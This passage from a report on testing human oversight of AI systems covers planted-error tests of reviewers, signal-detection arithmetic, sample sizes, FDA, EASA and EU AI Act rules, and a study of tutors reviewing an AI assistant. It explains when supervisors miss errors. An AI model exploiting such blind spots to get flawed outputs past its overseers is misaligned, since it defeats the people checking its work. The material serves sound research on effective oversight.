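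As with permission prompts, a high approval rate can come from a perfect reviewer or from one who reads nothing. The rate measures how often reviewers reject something, but not whether they reject the right things.

Ratings have a similar weakness. People felt more in control with TaskVM's undo functions but intervened no more successfully. Waypoint made developers more willing to let an agent proceed, but the study had no planted errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in its 2016 guidance on testing medical devices that a user might make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. Interviews can explain what observers saw, but the FDA does not accept them as a substitute for watching people work.

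Supervisors are particularly hard to judge when they have no reason to step in, because attentive and inattentive ones both do nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that the attentive supervisor still makes a difference, because they would have stopped a defective output if there had been one. Planting a defective output is one way to check whether a supervisor would stop it.

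### How to run a planted-error test

Suppose a firm's AI agent prepares payments to suppliers and a clerk approves or rejects each one. A test of the clerk's review might go as follows:

1. Define the errors that matter, and decide what response counts as success. Here the errors might be a changed bank account, an amount ten times too large and an invoice paid twice. The list should include rare errors if they could do serious harm, and changes nobody asked for, which Olson and Sarter's pilots were especially likely to miss.
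2. Plant the errors in realistic work, with the usual screens, deadlines and interruptions. Past incidents are a good source. The software must hold back a planted payment even if the clerk approves it.
3. Keep the errors about as rare as they are in practice. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.
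4. Recruit people who would really do the job, and give them only the training they would normally get. The FDA advises against using the manufacturer's own employees. It also wants some time to pass between training and testing, because people forget.
5. Let them work without help or commentary. Asking people to think aloud is useful in early design work, but it changes how they behave. They should know that they are taking part in a test, but they need not know which errors it contains until afterwards.
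6. Record how many errors they catch, how many sound payments they reject, how long they take to step in, and whether they recover fully. A clerk who spots a wrong payment after the bank has sent it has caught the error too late. One who cancels the payment but leaves the false account number on file has not finished recovering.
7. Find out why each miss happened.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that can guide the last step. An effective supervisor has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, can stay attentive and act on a decision, and wants to reduce the risk. A clerk who never saw the old account number lacked knowledge, and showing it on the screen might help. If the payment went ahead even though the clerk pressed "reject", the clerk lacked power, which training cannot fix. Sterz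 and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option".

An organisation can also keep testing supervisors after launch. Airport X-ray systems do this by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags, then displaying a message to the screener that the weapon was a test.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Suppose the firm compares two approval screens. With screen A, clerks reject 80% of the bad payments and 10% of the good ones. With screen B, they reject 95% of the bad ones and 45% of the good ones. Clerks catch more bad payments with screen B, but that might be only because it makes them more suspicious of every payment.

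*Signal detection theory* treats a person's ability to tell good from bad separately from their readiness to reject. It assumes that every payment arouses some suspicion and that the clerk rejects a payment when that suspicion exceeds a threshold. Suspicion of good payments follows a bell curve, and suspicion of bad ones follows a curve of the same shape, further up the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). If *d′* is zero, the clerk cannot tell good payments from bad ones.

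*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

A hit means rejecting a bad payment, and a false alarm means rejecting a good one. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28.

| Screen | Hits | False alarms | d′ | In 1,000 payments, 10 of them bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 8 caught, 99 good ones rejected |
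| B | 95% | 45% | 1.64 + 0.13 = 1.77 | 9.5 caught, 446 good ones rejected |

Clerks are better at telling errors from good payments with screen A. If they used it and rejected payments readily enough to catch 95% of errors, they would reject about 32% of the good payments instead of 45%. A firm that wants to catch more errors should therefore keep screen A and ask clerks to reject payments more readily.

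If the firm cannot change the clerks' threshold, the choice depends on costs, as in the earlier calculation of what a review is worth. For every thousand payments, switching from A to B catches 1.5 more bad ones and wrongly rejects about 347 more good ones. The switch saves money only if one missed error costs more than about 230 wrong rejections.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also treat monitoring as signal detection. They list three preconditions: evidence of a problem has to be available, and the supervisor has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Changing the threshold therefore doesn't help a clerk whose screen omits the evidence.

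### How many errors to plant

If people catch all 30 planted errors, the result supports only the claim that they catch about 90% or more of errors in the long run, at 95% confidence. People with a long-run detection rate of 90% would still catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time. The lower limit is 0.905, the thirtieth root of 0.05, because people with that detection rate would catch all 30 errors 5% of the time.

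| Errors caught | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | At least 82% |
| 29 of 30 | At least 85% |
| 30 of 30 | At least 90% |
| 59 of 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 of 299 | At least 99% |

These figures assume that the results are independent. Showing 30 errors to one clerk tells the firm mostly about that clerk, and if 30 clerks all see the same error, the firm learns little about other errors. If one payment in 100 is bad, the firm could have 30 clerks review 100 payments each, with one planted error per clerk and a different error for each. Realistic tests are expensive because this takes 3,000 reviews to produce 30 results.

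Comparing two designs takes even more planted errors. With 30 per screen, the gap between screens A and B could easily be due to chance, and the firm would need at least 200 per screen to tell them apart with any confidence. It could save time by planting errors more often on both screens. The comparison might still be fair, but the detection rates would probably be higher than in everyday work.

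The FDA generally recommends testing with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. A group that size has a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten. Such a test is a reasonable way to find common faults, but it can't show that a serious error is rare. The FDA asks manufacturers to analyse the causes of errors instead of calculating an error rate.

### What regulators ask to see

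Among these regulators, the FDA comes closest to asking for a planted-error test. In August 2026, it reissued its guidance as *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), after announcing that it planned only minor updates. Under the 2016 text, manufacturers should watch representative users perform every critical task with the final design in realistic conditions. A critical task is one in which an error could cause serious harm. Observers also record close calls, in which a user makes an error but recovers before it does harm. If serious errors remain, manufacturers cannot simply promise more training without data showing that the training works.

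These tests provide evidence of performance, but they focus on errors in using the device. Unless the manufacturer treats catching the device's own errors as a critical task, the tests don't show whether a doctor would catch them.

Not every product needs a new test. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), in use since 1 August, sorts submissions into three categories. In one of the FDA's examples, replacing an infusion pump's monochrome screen with a touchscreen puts it in the category that requires new validation results. In another, a company that improves an algorithm for detecting gastrointestinal lesions but leaves the screen unchanged needs to submit only a justification and a short summary.

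The second example overlooks how supervision changes when a machine improves. If the old algorithm missed one lesion in 10 and the new one misses one in 100, doctors may search less carefully for the missed lesions, which may also be harder to see. This changes the doctor's task even if the screen stays the same, so it would be worth testing doctors with planted misses.

European aviation rules for AI are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published draft specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and a second proposal is meant to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role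 is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how the design handles alerts, override and training. The paper does not set an error-detection rate or a test for supervisors.

EASA also suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If a person verifies them, that person's detection rate becomes part of the safety case, and the authority should ask to see it.

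Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and bring the system to a safe stop. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

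Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective, but a company might try to comply by showing only that certain features exist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that there is a stop button and that someone has told the supervisor about automation bias, whereas an experiment would measure whether supervisors detect bad outputs and override them correctly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes both kinds of check, such as whether operators can supervise and intervene, and whether the system keeps an audit trail.

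Experiments cost more than checklists and need specialists, and their results may not apply to another workplace or the next version of the system. Langer and colleagues therefore suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can clearly confirm that a system has a stop button without testing whether supervisors press it in time. It would be safer to decide based on the harm a missed error could cause, and to require an experiment when that harm is severe.

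Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control, two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. Hospitals' experience with double-checks suggests that keeping the two checks separate will be the difficult part, and an auditor won't be able to tell from two signatures whether they were.

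### Documenting who oversees what

Before testing supervision, an organisation has to know who is supposed to catch which errors. Gaube and colleagues offer a three-part template for recording this. The first part describes the task, the AI system and how it is known to fail, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The second describes the oversight in the same way, including the overseers' skills, authority and tools. The third sets out how the overseers monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene.

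Gaube and colleagues recommend filling in the template's oversight parts for at least three layers. *Real-time* oversight deals with single outputs, *systemic* oversight with patterns across many outputs, and *compliance* oversight with legal and contractual duties. Their main example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The template does not include planted-error tests, so the last column of the table suggests one for each layer.

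| Layer | Who oversees | Possible intervention | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologist | Correct the report for one patient | Mix in scans that the tool has marked wrongly |
| Systemic | Clinical safety officer | Refer a pattern of errors so that the hospital limits or suspends the tool | Supply records in which accuracy slowly falls |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Require retraining of the model | Supply patient reports that show a breach of the rules |

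Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. This finding is useful, but the trials did not measure whether supervisors caught more errors afterwards. Gaube and colleagues also warn that having overseers can create an illusion of control and make the overseers scapegoats when something fails.

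### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for a three-month lecture period. An AI chat assistant helped 159 statistics students with exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor read at least five of the anonymised chats a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

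The study uses Baum and Laux's distinction between a human supervisor who acts as a gate and one who acts as a switch. A gate must approve every output, as under management by consent, while a switch can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. Baum and Laux count only the switch as oversight, and only if the person is prepared and able to intervene. Faas and colleagues conclude that a gate that people pass through routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

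This is a sound warning to regulators, because requiring a click doesn't show anything about the person clicking, but it goes too far as a claim about results. Anthropic's testers approved most of what they saw and still stopped about one dangerous command in seven. A switch, in Baum and Laux's sense, can also fail, as when pilots watched a false mode label without reacting. The tutors were switches too, but their comments changed the assistant only once during the study.

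By the middle of the period, the tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether it had any effect. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes, based partly on Faas, Kerstan and colleagues' *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025):

- a filter for choosing which chats to review
- a way to save chats for later
- feedback on the tutors' own comments
- a page for sharing chats with other tutors
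- messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' earlier comments

Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page most. Seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, and the eighth reported no change, but they still doubted that their comments mattered. In discussion, they said that sharing chats created a sense of community, yet all but one rated the work as equally sociable or less sociable than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new page may have made tutors more aware of the contact they lacked. If so, a design can lower a rating by raising people's expectations.

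The study can't show which of the changes worked, because it had only eight people, no comparison group and about three weeks of use. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they found. For example, a filter that lets people choose the most interesting chats makes the job less dull, but it may leave errors in the dull chats unread.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as an error. One noticed having criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. Several asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface can show people where they disagree, but that somebody responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave. For example, until the teaching team decides how much of a solution a hint may give away, nobody can test tutors with an overly generous hint, because there is no standard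 for judging whether a tutor was right to let it pass.
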